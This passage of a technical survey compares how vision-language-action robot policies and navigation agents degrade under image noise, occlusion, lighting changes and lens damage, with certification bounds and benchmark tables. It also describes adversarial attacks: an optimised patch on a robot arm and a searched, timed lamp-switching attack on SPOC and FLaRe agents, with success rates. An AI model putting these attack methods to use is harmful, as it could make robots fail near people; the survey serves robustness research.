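| 500 black pixels | 1% | about 1 | 22 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.20$ | 100% | about 0.9 | 78 |
| Uniform haze of 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 | 78 |
| Black or saturated patch | 12% | about 1 | 78 |
| Black lines over half the frame | 50% | about 1 | 158 |
| Black frame | 100% | about 1 | 224 |

The 12% is only a rough equivalent. Clipping removes about a fifth of the noise energy, which lowers the matching area to 9.4%. The match also depends on brightness. Blacking out a dark mug with pixel values of 0.2 produces a squared change of 0.04 per value, while saturating it produces 0.64. No measure of size reflects whether the patch covers the mug or an empty corner of the table.

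### Random noise and the worst case

Suppose a policy turns left when a linear score, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, is positive and turns right otherwise. Independent noise adds $\sum_i w_i \varepsilon_i$ to the score. Most of these terms cancel, and the typical shift is $\sigma\|w\|_2$. An attacker who knows the weights can choose a perturbation $\delta$ proportional to $w$, so that every term moves the score in the same direction. If $\delta$ has the same L2 size as the noise, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, it shifts the score by $\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2$. This worst-case shift is $\sqrt{d}$ times the typical shift from noise, or about 388 times for the image above.

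An attacker confined to a patch covering 12% of the values keeps about a third of this advantage if the weights are evenly spread. The weights in the patch then have $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$ times the length of $w$, so concentrating all the energy there has $\sqrt{0.12} \times 388 \approx 134$ times the effect of noise. This ignores the limits on pixel values. If each value in the patch can only move to 0 or 1, whichever is worse, and all weights have equal magnitude, the factor is 116.

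An unoptimised patch can cause anywhere from almost no damage to the full damage, depending on the signs of the weights. The next table lists the typical shift in the score as a multiple of the shift from noise, for weights of equal magnitude and changes with an L2 size of 78. Only the patches keep pixel values within the allowed limits.

| Change | Signs of the weights vary at random | All weights have the same sign |
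|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 1 |
| Black or saturated patch, fixed | 1 | 116 |
| Uniform haze | 1 | 388 |
| Optimised patch | 116 | 116 |
| Optimised change to the whole frame | 388 | 388 |

Haze is the worst possible change for a score that responds to overall brightness, and it has no effect on a score whose positive and negative weights cancel exactly. Noise has the same effect on both. The linear model therefore can't rank light against dropout unless the weights are known, but it predicts that noise should be mild for its energy.

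Deep networks are nonlinear but can behave as if they were linear near a given image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the argument to image classifiers whose decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the label changes, are nearly flat. They let an attacker search within $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. The smallest change that alters the label within those directions is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the smallest such change in any direction. The case $m = 1$ is random noise, and comparing it with $m = 0.12d$ reproduces the factor of 134 between noise and the restricted search.

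They checked the formula on four combinations of network and image collection, using 1,000 images for each, with $m$ ranging from all the directions down to a hundredth of them. The measured sizes averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. But a real patch is a block of neighbouring pixels rather than a random set of directions. The closest test to a real patch used combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random places and sizes. A pattern of these words too faint to see still changed the label, so the result doesn't depend entirely on random directions.

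A network's errors under noise also indicate how close its worst case lies. In a linear model that errs on a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at a distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with small images of 3,072 values. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts an error at a distance of 0.23, while a typical noisy copy lies at 5.54. For the larger image and $\sigma = 0.20$, the distances would be 0.47 and 78. When Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several deep classifiers, most images came close to the linear prediction. One exception was a network for handwritten digits, where training against attacks had increased the resistance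 to small optimised changes but not to noise.

A network that tolerates noise may not tolerate light. Ford and colleagues compared a classifier trained on noisy photographs with one trained on clean photographs. Training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, and under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, from 38.0% to 66.4%. But it lowered accuracy under artificial fog from 60.0% to 54.0%, and under reduced contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%. Fog and low contrast resemble glare from a dirty lens more than noise does. The gain on noise was also fragile. At the strongest noise setting, the noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly, but only 10% after the noisy images were compressed as JPEGs, and many cameras compress their images too.

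These experiments concern labels, whereas an arm's command is several continuous numbers. A small change $\delta$ to the image shifts the command by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each number to each pixel value. For a command of seven numbers and an image of $d$ pixel values, the worst case is at least $\sqrt{d/7} \approx 147$ times the typical effect of noise of equal size. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and an L2 size of 78 isn't small. The factors are therefore more reliable for estimating how much fainter an optimised change can be while having the same effect as noise, and less reliable for predicting how much worse a strong one will be.

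They also assume an attacker who sets every pixel separately. A lamp has perhaps six adjustable numbers, for position, brightness and colour. In the random-direction model, searching over six directions gains a factor of only about $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ over one random direction. Li and colleagues' search over a lamp's brightness adjusts only one number at each step, so in theory it can gain little from any one image. It can gain more by changing the light at the right moments in an episode.

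### Averaging over frames

If a camera looks at a motionless scene, the average of $n$ frames with independent noise has a deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Averaging sixteen frames reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.20 to 0.05 and the L2 size of the error from 78 to 19. An error of the same initial size from a dead patch or a steady haze stays at 78 however many frames the software averages.

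Averaging frames reduces real noise more slowly if part of the noise persists from frame to frame. If the noise in any two frames has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average over $n$ frames is $\sigma\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is 0.079 after 16 frames and never falls below 0.063. Averaging also doesn't remove the shift in average brightness that clipping causes. A moving robot must also align the frames before averaging them, or the picture will blur.

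Random black lines fall between these cases. If each frame loses a new random half of its lines, the chance that a given line is missing from five frames in a row is $0.5^5$, about 3%. But plain averaging would make the picture half as bright because it counts the black values as measurements, so the software has to recognise the missing lines and leave them out of the average.

A policy that sees one frame at a time can still benefit from averaging, because its movements add up. Suppose a gripper estimates its sideways distance $e_t$ from a bowl with an error $n_t$, and covers a fifth of the estimated distance at each step:

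$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.2\,(e_t + n_t).$$

If $n_t$ is independent from step to step with a standard deviation of 10 mm, the gripper settles around the correct position with a standard deviation of only 3.3 mm. If $n_t$ is always 10 mm, perhaps because a patch of glare hides one rim of the bowl, the gripper settles 10 mm to the side. Feedback can't correct this offset because it relies on the camera measurements that contain the error.

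A constant fault can also leave a robot stuck. If a deterministic policy without memory stops because a black square hides its target, the next image will be the same, and so will the next action. Noise that changes with each image alters the input and may set the arm moving again. In theory, then, noise should cause jittery movement, while fixed damage should cause consistent misses or a standstill.

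### Compounding error and recovery

Most policies in this field learn by imitating recordings of an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap between such a policy and its expert can grow with the square of the task's length. This happens because the policy acts in a closed loop, so one mistake can lead to situations the expert never visited, which can cause more mistakes.

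Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy errs in a situation typical of the expert, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. The total cost $J$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. There are tasks in which the extra cost really does grow this fast. If no recovery is possible, a mistake at step 10 of 220 spoils the remaining 210 steps as well.

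Ross and colleagues also give a milder bound for tasks that allow recovery. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. A gripper that has drifted to the left of a bowl can move back, but it can't undo knocking the bowl off the table. A wrong action can therefore add little cost at one moment of a task and a lot at another.

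An episode of 220 steps, the limit in LIBERO-MOR, shows how a small increase in errors can produce a large drop in success. Suppose mistakes are independent, and that image damage raises their probability from 0.1% to 1% per step:

| Error probability per step | Episodes without any error | Expected cost without recovery | Bound on cost if $u = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 23 steps | 1.1 steps |
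| 1% | 11% | 132 steps | 11 steps |

If a single mistake ruins the task, success falls from 80% to 11% even though the policy still acts correctly at 99% of steps. If recovery takes at most five steps, the robot loses little time in either case. Two perturbations that cause the same number of wrong actions can therefore produce very different success rates, depending on when the mistakes occur. This is why searching for the most damaging time to apply a perturbation can be effective even when the perturbation is weak on any one image.

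The small $\epsilon$ in the recovery bound is hard to achieve when a policy has been trained only on situations the expert encountered. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to let the learner act, have the expert give the correct action for every situation the learner reaches, and add those answers to the training data. Doing this with damaged images would teach the policy to recover from the mistakes the damage causes.

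Later results for ordinary imitation are more encouraging. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. The analysis assumes a deterministic expert, one set of network parameters for all time steps, and a network that can represent the expert exactly. Under these conditions, the bound on the gap grows only linearly with the length of the task if every step can earn a reward. If the total reward has a fixed maximum, as it does when a task either succeeds or fails, the bound has no separate dependence on length. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker, episodes of 50 to 500 steps gave similar results.

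The two analyses are compatible. Foster and colleagues accept that a given error rate can do quadratic damage, but show that training with sufficient demonstrations can lower the error rate enough to compensate. Their guarantee applies when the robot works in the same conditions as the demonstrations. It no longer applies to a policy trained on clean images when the camera fails, because nothing in the policy's training limits its error rate on damaged images.

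### What can be proved

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a network's output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by adding Gaussian noise on purpose. Their method makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. If the winning label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change with an L2 size below

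$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. For example, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and two labels, winning 97.7% of the votes gives $R = 0.5$. The proof considers every classifier that could have produced these votes and finds that the most fragile one is linear. Because the true network might be that one, the votes alone can't justify a larger radius.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.0. Even the larger radius is much smaller than the faults in the size table. It covers about eight pixels of average brightness turning black, or a change of less than 6 grey levels in every value of a patch over 12% of the frame. Noise of 0.20 has a size of 78, far outside that radius. But random noise doesn't need a worst-case proof, since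 testers can run the robot under it many times and put a confidence interval on the success rate.

The method is also slow. Certifying one photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. Making a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, which would allow fewer than seven frames per second on the hardware of the time. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of smoothing noise that protect sets of different shapes, including some that allow larger changes in some directions than in others.

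A certificate for one image does not cover an attacker who watches the robot and reacts. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem for whole episodes. Their agent adds Gaussian noise to each new observation before choosing an action. The attacker has one L2 budget $B$ for the entire episode and can save it for the moments that matter most. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ without an attack, its success under any attack within the budget is at least

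$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

An agent with $p = 90\%$, $\sigma = 0.20$ and $B = 0.20$ is guaranteed to succeed at least 61% of the time. But changing a single value in a single frame by 51 grey levels uses up the attacker's whole budget. One dead pixel of average brightness has an L2 size of about 1 in each frame and almost 15 over 220 frames, which reduces the guarantee to zero. The total grows because the formula counts a permanent fault as a new change in every frame.

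Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two simple control tasks and on the video games Pong and Freeway, with greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. In a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, the guaranteed score was higher than what an undefended agent scored under an actual attack. The guarantees did not extend well to full games. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also certifies a minimum total reward, again for changes of limited size.

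Light patches and dead regions need a certificate that limits the area of the damage instead of its strength. Voting can also provide this. Suppose a policy makes 224 separate decisions about an image, each from a vertical band 19 pixels wide, with one band starting at every column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most $32 + 19 - 1 = 50$ bands. If the winning action leads by more than 100 votes, the patch cannot change the outcome, whether it is a laser spot, a sticker or a black square. A square patch covering 12% of the frame is 78 pixels wide and touches 96 bands, so the winner needs at least 209 of the 224 votes if the rest go to one rival. In most robot tasks, bands that each show less than a tenth of the scene are unlikely to agree that often.

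This guarantee does not cover haze outside the patch, or the darkening of the whole image when the camera shortens its exposure. It also fails if a single horizontal line is lost, because that line crosses every band. The guarantee applies to only one decision at a time. Kumar and colleagues point out that step-by-step certificates stop being useful for the whole episode if even one step fails, because the robot may then leave the path for which the other certificates hold.

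If a camera fails completely and its image stays black for the rest of the episode, an attacker can optimise only the step at which the failure starts. An episode of 220 steps has 220 possible starting steps, so testers can try them all in simulation.

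## Fixed corruptions compared in simulation

A simulator can run the same robot through the same tasks many times and change only the image corruption. Researchers have done this with robot arms, navigation agents and a driving model, and each team chose its own corruption strengths.

### Gaussian noise and lost pixels

When Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested π0.5, a successor to the flow-matching model π0, it completed 90% of the long LIBERO tasks on clean images and 87% under Gaussian noise with a deviation of 0.20. Black lines over 20% of the frame lowered success to 62%, and black lines over half of it lowered success to 2%. The smaller model SmolVLA faced the same damage on LIBERO and on Meta-World:

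| Damage | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 43% | 58% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.20$ | 87% | 13% | 27.6% |
| Simulated water drops | 68% | 11% | 40% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 16% | 33% |
| Black lines over 20% of the frame | 62% | 1% | 20% |
| Black lines over 50% of the frame | 2% | 0% | 20.6% |

The noise hardly affected π0.5, but SmolVLA lost 70% of its successes on LIBERO and about half on Meta-World. The two models differ in size, training data and design, so this test can't show why π0.5 was less affected. The black square did far more harm than noise to π0.5, but about the same or slightly less to SmolVLA. Only the black lines did more harm than noise in all three columns.

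Some of these differences may be chance. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues don't report how many episodes they ran, but every LIBERO rate in the table is a whole percentage, as it would be with 100 episodes. If they ran 100, the difference between 90% and 87% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the noise may not have harmed π0.5. SmolVLA's 16% under the square and 13% under noise are equally hard to tell apart. π0.5's 22-point gap between the square and noise is too large to attribute to chance.

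The harm from black lines may come from how these networks process an image. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square pieces, often 14 pixels wide, and turns each piece into one token. A black square in the centre leaves most pieces intact, but lines covering half the frame damage nearly all of them. Noise also affects every piece, but it largely averages out within each one, whereas the lines halve the average brightness. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues did not test this explanation.

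On Meta-World, SmolVLA did no worse with half the frame missing than with a fifth missing. Perhaps it can complete about 20% of these tasks by repeating learned movements that need little visual guidance, in which case stronger damage would not push success below that level.

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared Gaussian noise with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They tested a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, running five trials per task with a limit of 200 steps per trial. The table gives the share of episodes that failed.

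| Perturbation | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 30$ | 21.4% | 86.7% | 19.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| Speckle, strength 0.3 | 33.3% | 87.0% | 45.2% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Salt-and-pepper, strength 0.02 | 76.2% | 96.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| Optimised patch on the robot's arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Salt-and-pepper noise caused more failures than Gaussian noise in every suite, even though it probably changed the images less. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 30, presumably in grey levels, or 0.118 on the 0–1 scale, which gives an average squared change of 0.014 per pixel value. If the salt-and-pepper noise replaced 2% of the pixels, its average squared change was about 0.007. In a linear model, two kinds of independent noise with the same average squared change have the same typical effect, so this result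 is evidence that OpenVLA doesn't respond linearly to damage of this size. Yan and colleagues suggest that isolated jumps in brightness disrupt the network's visual features more than evenly spread noise does.

The paper's text gives a failure rate of 83.3% for speckle, but the four suites average about 54%, which matches the table. The higher figure wrongly makes speckle look nearly as harmful as salt-and-pepper noise.

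The patch on the arm is the only optimised perturbation in the table. Yan and colleagues used the network's gradients to find a pattern that pushed its actions as far as possible from the correct ones. They report no result for a plain patch of the same size in the same place, so the 100% figure doesn't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of covering part of the arm.

The failure rate depended as much on the type of task as on the type of noise. Under Gaussian noise, it ranged from 19% on the Goal suite to 87% on the Object suite, where the arm always places a grocery item in a basket, possibly because the model already failed more often on the Object tasks even with clean images.

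### Missing and doubtful baselines

Yan and colleagues give no failure rate for clean images. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time on the original tasks. If it failed as often on clean images in Yan and colleagues' test, noise would account for only about half of the 48.5% failure rate. This estimate is rough because the two tests have different setups, perhaps including different step limits.

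Yan and colleagues may have counted only episodes that succeed on clean images. Five trials on each of ten tasks should give multiples of 1/50, but under noise the published rates are, apart from rounding, multiples of 1/42 for Spatial and Goal, 1/30 for Object and 1/24 for Long. If these denominators are the numbers of episodes that succeed on clean images, they total 138 out of 200, or 69%, which is not far from OpenVLA's 76.5% in *LIBERO-Plus*. The clean failure rate would then be zero by definition, and the whole 48.5% would come from noise and chance. But Yan and colleagues define the failure rate simply as one minus the success rate, so it is unclear whether they counted this way.

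Chen and colleagues ran 93,800 episodes with seven models. For each setting of each perturbation, every model ran 200 episodes, made up of 40 tasks with five random seeds each. Of the 22 perturbations, occlusion did the most harm, with a mean relative robustness of 32.7%. Occlusion covers 10%, 20% or 40% of the image with a randomly shaped polygon. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, which is about 3, 8 or 13 grey levels.

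The two lighting perturbations change the simulated lamp before the image exists. "Brightness" makes the light stronger or weaker, with a change of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.75 in its intensity. "Shadow" turns the light source a little and dims it to 90%, 64% or 34% of its normal strength, while the ambient light drops to 95%, 78% or 50%. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, UniVLA, GR00T-N1.7 and TBD-VLA, relative robustness at each severity was:

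| Perturbation | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 71.2% | 67.9% | 62.6% |
| Brightness | 70.4% | 71.5% | 67.6% |
| Shadow | 70.0% | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| Occlusion | 51.7% | 35.2% | 16.4% |

Including the other two models, AVA-VLA and CogACT, does not change the pattern. The medium settings then average 68.1% for noise, 70.3% for brightness, 70.1% for shadow and 31.8% for occlusion.

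The scores in the mild column are hard to believe. Noise of 3 grey levels is almost invisible, yet it appears to reduce these models' successes by more than a quarter. For π0.5, success falls from 97% to 74% under mild noise and stays at about 74% under every brightness and shadow setting. It also falls to 76% when the images are clean and the only error is about half a degree in the arm's joint-angle readings. Such different small disturbances are unlikely to do nearly the same harm, so something else common to the perturbed runs probably lowered the scores.

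Chen and colleagues do not explain this loss. The limit of 220 steps may be the cause. Ten of the 40 tasks are long, so a robot that ran out of time on all ten and completed the rest would score 75%, almost exactly what π0.5 scored. But Chen and colleagues describe the same limit for all runs, and π0.5 scored 97% on clean images and 93% with five extra objects on the table, so it must have completed some long tasks in those runs. The 93% is also strange, because π0.5 scored only 75.5% with a single extra object.

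Until someone finds the cause, the mild-noise score is a safer baseline than the clean score. Relative to that baseline, strong noise preserves about 88% of successes, mild occlusion 73% and strong occlusion 23%. Occlusion is still by far the most harmful of the four, and the damage grows with the covered area.

### Changes of lighting

For four of the five models in the table, the success rate rose or fell by no more than 4 points between the mild and strong brightness settings. The exception was UniVLA, whose success rate fell from 56% to 45% under brightness changes, from 52.5% to 37% under shadow, and from 57% to 35% under noise.

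*LIBERO-Plus* does not directly compare lighting with random sensor noise, because its "sensor noise" category adds no random noise. That category consists of motion blur, Gaussian blur (a smoothing filter, not a form of Gaussian noise), zoom blur, distortion as if through textured glass, and fog, which is closer to glare than to electronic noise. The lighting category changes the colour and direction of the light, the bright reflections on objects, and whether objects cast shadows.

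| Model | Clean | Lighting | Blur and fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 19.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 25.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 51.4% |
| Mean of all ten models | 90.6% | 61.0% | 50.8% |

The label matters because UniVLA's 25.3% could be mistaken for a severe weakness to noise. In tests by Chen and colleagues, UniVLA succeeded in 51% of episodes under medium Gaussian noise but in only 2% under a medium loss of focus. π0.5 succeeded in 70% under the strongest noise and in none under the strongest loss of focus. Blur removes the fine edges that noise only obscures, and a policy that copes with one can fail under the other.

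Lighting had a much larger effect on models with a single camera. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA use only a fixed camera that views the whole scene, and each lost about 50 points or more under changed lighting. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist and lost 11 points, while a version without the wrist camera lost 27. *LIBERO-Plus* attributes the smaller loss to the wrist camera's close-up view, which changes less with the lighting and shows where the gripper is relative to the object. The comparison is imperfect because the version without a wrist camera was trained separately.

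The choice of test cases also affects the gap between lighting and blur. *LIBERO-Plus* generated 2,000 candidate tasks per category, then removed those that most models could solve and balanced the rest across subtypes. This left 1,142 lighting tasks and 1,601 tasks with blur or fog. On the candidates, the ten models averaged 61.0% under lighting and 50.8% under blur and fog. On the final set, they averaged 67.1% and 49.1%. The gap grew from 10 to 18 points, although the models and the definitions of the damage stayed the same. Every model scored higher on lighting even though easy tasks had been removed, presumably because the balancing changed the mix of lighting effects.

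In real use, several kinds of damage can occur at once, as in a dark room where the image is both dim and noisy. *LIBERO-Plus* tested pairs of perturbations on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each combination. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate on clean images, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates under each perturbation alone, and $s_{11}$ the rate under both. If each perturbation reduced success by the same factor with or without the other, then

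$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

With the rates in the table, this predicts $85.8 \times 76.7 / 97.1 \approx 67.8\%$ for lighting and blur together. The measured rates for pairs were consistently lower than predicted, so combining the results of separate tests would overstate OpenVLA-OFT's robustness.

### Navigation and driving agents

*ROBUSTNAV*, a 2021 test of navigation agents, lets us compare the effects of corruptions on single-image classification and closed-loop navigation. It used small wheeled robots in simulated apartments, trained by trial and error with a reward for reaching the goal, before VLA models became common. In one task the robot drives to given coordinates using a positioning sensor, and in the other it must find a kind of object, such as a television, using only its camera. The next table also gives the accuracy of an image classifier of the same type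 as the agents' vision network. Low light, speckle and dirt are at the strongest of five levels.

| Damage | Labelling photographs | Reaching coordinates | Finding an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 98.8% | 31.1% |
| Low light | 35.8% | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Cracked lens | 57.7% | 82.1% | 7.2% |
| Speckle | 7.8% | 67.4% | 9.0% |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | 19.7% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

Speckle was the worst of these for labelling photographs, but dirt on the lens harmed the robot that drove to coordinates twice as much as speckle did. That robot may need only the rough positions of the walls and furniture. Speckle leaves large shapes visible, while dirt and drops can hide part of an obstacle or look like one. *ROBUSTNAV* doesn't test this explanation, but its results confirm that accuracy on single images predicts a robot's behaviour poorly.

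The difference between low light and speckle also depends on the task. It was 27 points when the robot drove to coordinates and less than 2 points when it had to find an object. With 1,095 episodes per condition, a 2-point gap could easily be chance. The robot must recognise an object to find it, so damage that hides details can make the robot fail even when it can still steer around the furniture.

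For the robot that drove to coordinates, speckle raised the average number of blocked movements, mostly collisions, from 2.6 to 8.6 per episode, and defocus blur raised it to 14.6. The robot almost never stopped in the wrong place, because the positioning sensor gave its distance from the goal.

Robots that had to find an object often failed to stop at the right time. On clean images, they failed to stop 79% of the time when the target was in range, and speckle raised this to 92%. Stops with the target out of range also rose, from 62% to 74%. To measure how much these errors mattered, the testers ended episodes automatically once the target was in range. This raised success by 7 points on clean images and by 14 points when blur and a steering fault occurred together.

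Image damage barely affected robots that drove to coordinates if they also had a depth sensor. With a damaged colour image and undamaged depth readings, they succeeded 98.7% of the time under speckle and 98.9% with dirt on the lens. Image damage therefore had a large effect on the camera-only robot because it had no other way to measure distance to obstacles.

Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, writes a short explanation of the situation along with its planned path. Researchers ran it on 1,996 driving scenarios with Gaussian noise at four strengths, two extremes of lighting and two levels of fog. When the corruption changed the written explanation, the planned path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. A changed explanation could serve as a warning sign, but this doesn't mean that the change in wording caused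 the change of path, since strong corruption could cause both.

This test almost certainly did not run in closed loop. There were nine conditions, including the clean images, and nine times 1,996 is 17,964, which matches the reported total of about 18,000 runs. Each run apparently produced one plan from one recorded scene, and the car never drove along it. A deviation of 21.8 metres is therefore a change in the plan, which a moving car might correct a moment later, or might crash before correcting.

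The path error grew roughly linearly with the standard deviation of the noise, which was set to 10, 30, 50 and 70. A straight-line fit had an $R^2$ of 0.957, where 1 would be perfect, but four noise levels are too few to establish that the relationship is linear. If the error grew with the square of the deviation, a straight line fitted to the same four noise levels would still have an $R^2$ of 0.952, and the error would rise much faster under stronger noise.

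### Unequal severity

Most of the rankings above compare perturbations of very different sizes. The next table gives the size of each perturbation in the robot-arm tests as the average squared change per pixel value. It uses the same simplifications as the earlier table of sizes and treats covered areas as black.

| Perturbation | Average squared change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.05$ (Chen and colleagues) | 0.0025 | Relative robustness 63% |
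| Salt-and-pepper, 2% of pixels (Yan and colleagues) | 0.007 | 85% of episodes fail |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.118$ (Yan and colleagues) | 0.014 | 48% of episodes fail |
| Occlusion of 10% (Chen and colleagues) | 0.033 | Relative robustness 52% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.20$ (Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues) | 0.040 | Relative robustness 97% (π0.5), 30% (SmolVLA) |
| Black lines over 20% (Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues) | 0.067 | Relative robustness 69% (π0.5), 2% (SmolVLA) |
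| Occlusion of 40% (Chen and colleagues) | 0.13 | Relative robustness 16% |
| Black lines over 50% (Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues) | 0.17 | Relative robustness 2% (π0.5), 0% (SmolVLA) |

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the mildest occlusion is about 13 times as large as the strongest noise. Their finding that occlusion is the worst visual perturbation is therefore weak evidence that losing image regions is inherently worse than noise. With noise up to 0.20 and occlusion up to 5%, the order might have been reversed.

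The black lines and noise chosen by Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues are closer in size. To match the noise, the lines would have to cover about 12% of the frame. Nobody tested that setting, but linear interpolation between the clean score and the score at 20% coverage gives a rough estimate. For π0.5 it is 73%, still well below the 87% under noise. For SmolVLA it is 18% on LIBERO and 35% on Meta-World, both higher than its scores under noise. At equal size, black lines probably harm π0.5 more than noise does, but they may harm SmolVLA less.

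The result for salt-and-pepper noise is stronger evidence, because this noise did more harm than Gaussian noise even though its squared change was about half as large. Even if 2% of the pixels turned black and another 2% white, the squared change would have been about equal for the two kinds of noise. But this result comes from one model and probably fewer than 200 episodes per kind of noise. The noise also affected different pixels in every frame, so the result may not hold for dead pixels, which stay in the same place.

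Lighting is harder to place on the scale because the simulator calculates its effect on each surface. In an extreme case, the only lamp in a scene might drop to a quarter of its strength. If pixel values are proportional to light, the average squared change is 0.19, or 75 times that of the strongest noise used by Chen and colleagues. Yet their models did slightly better under the strongest brightness setting than under that noise. Many VLA models seem to cope well with an overall change in brightness, perhaps because their training photographs came from both dark and bright places. But OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 4.4% in *LIBERO-Plus*, so this isn't true of every model or every change in the colour and direction of light. None of these tests included a fixed patch of glare in the camera's view, so light patches are missing from the ranking.

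The same noise setting can degrade the network's input by different amounts. Yan and colleagues captured images at 768 by 768 pixels and shrank them to 224 by 224 for the network. If they added the noise before shrinking, and the shrinking averaged neighbouring pixels, the noise's standard deviation would have dropped from 30 grey levels to about 9.

Squared change is also only one way to match perturbations, and someone deploying a robot may care more about how often each fault occurs. Noise of 0.20 requires near darkness, while a drop of water can cover a tenth of a lens on any rainy day. Chen and colleagues weight all 22 perturbations equally in their overall score and note that a real deployment may need different weights.

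A fairer comparison would report how strong each perturbation must be to halve success. The published results allow this for π0.5 under occlusion. Its success falls to half the clean score when the polygon covers about 18% of the image, and to half the score under mild noise at about 27%. Gaussian noise of the same size would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 or 0.30, respectively. The strongest noise in these tests of π0.5 had a standard deviation of 0.20 and left its success almost unchanged.

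## Light and patches chosen to cause failure

Nearly all the corruptions in the simulated comparisons followed a fixed rule. A search for the worst case may find a light or pattern that does more harm than a random one, or it may find a failure only because it tests the robot more times. To tell which, researchers need either a control with the same number of random tries or a fresh test of whatever the search found.

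### Searching for a harmful lamp setting

Li and colleagues attacked the navigation agents SPOC and FLaRe with a single simulated lamp that lights the whole scene. They first looked for a constant brightness that kept the agent far from its goal, scoring each run by

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\, d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the agent's distance from the goal at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The factor $t/T$ gives late errors more weight. Each round compared a slightly brighter and a slightly darker run and moved towards the setting with the larger $J$. Occasionally they moved the other way, so that the search wouldn't get stuck.

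The second stage keeps the brightness from the first. It simulates the next step with the lamp on and with it off, and switches the lamp whenever doing so would leave the agent facing further away from the goal.

The table shows the results for finding an object. Length is the average number of steps over all episodes, including those that fail in normal light.

| Lighting | SPOC, attack success | SPOC, length | FLaRe, attack success | FLaRe, length |
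|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% by definition | 115 | 0% by definition | 104 |
| Random constant brightness | 23% | 129 | 12% | 122 |
| Searched constant brightness | 60% | 131 | 47% | 154 |
| Searched brightness, random switching | 86% | – | 48% | – |
| Searched brightness, timed switching | 96% | 234 | 53% | 186 |
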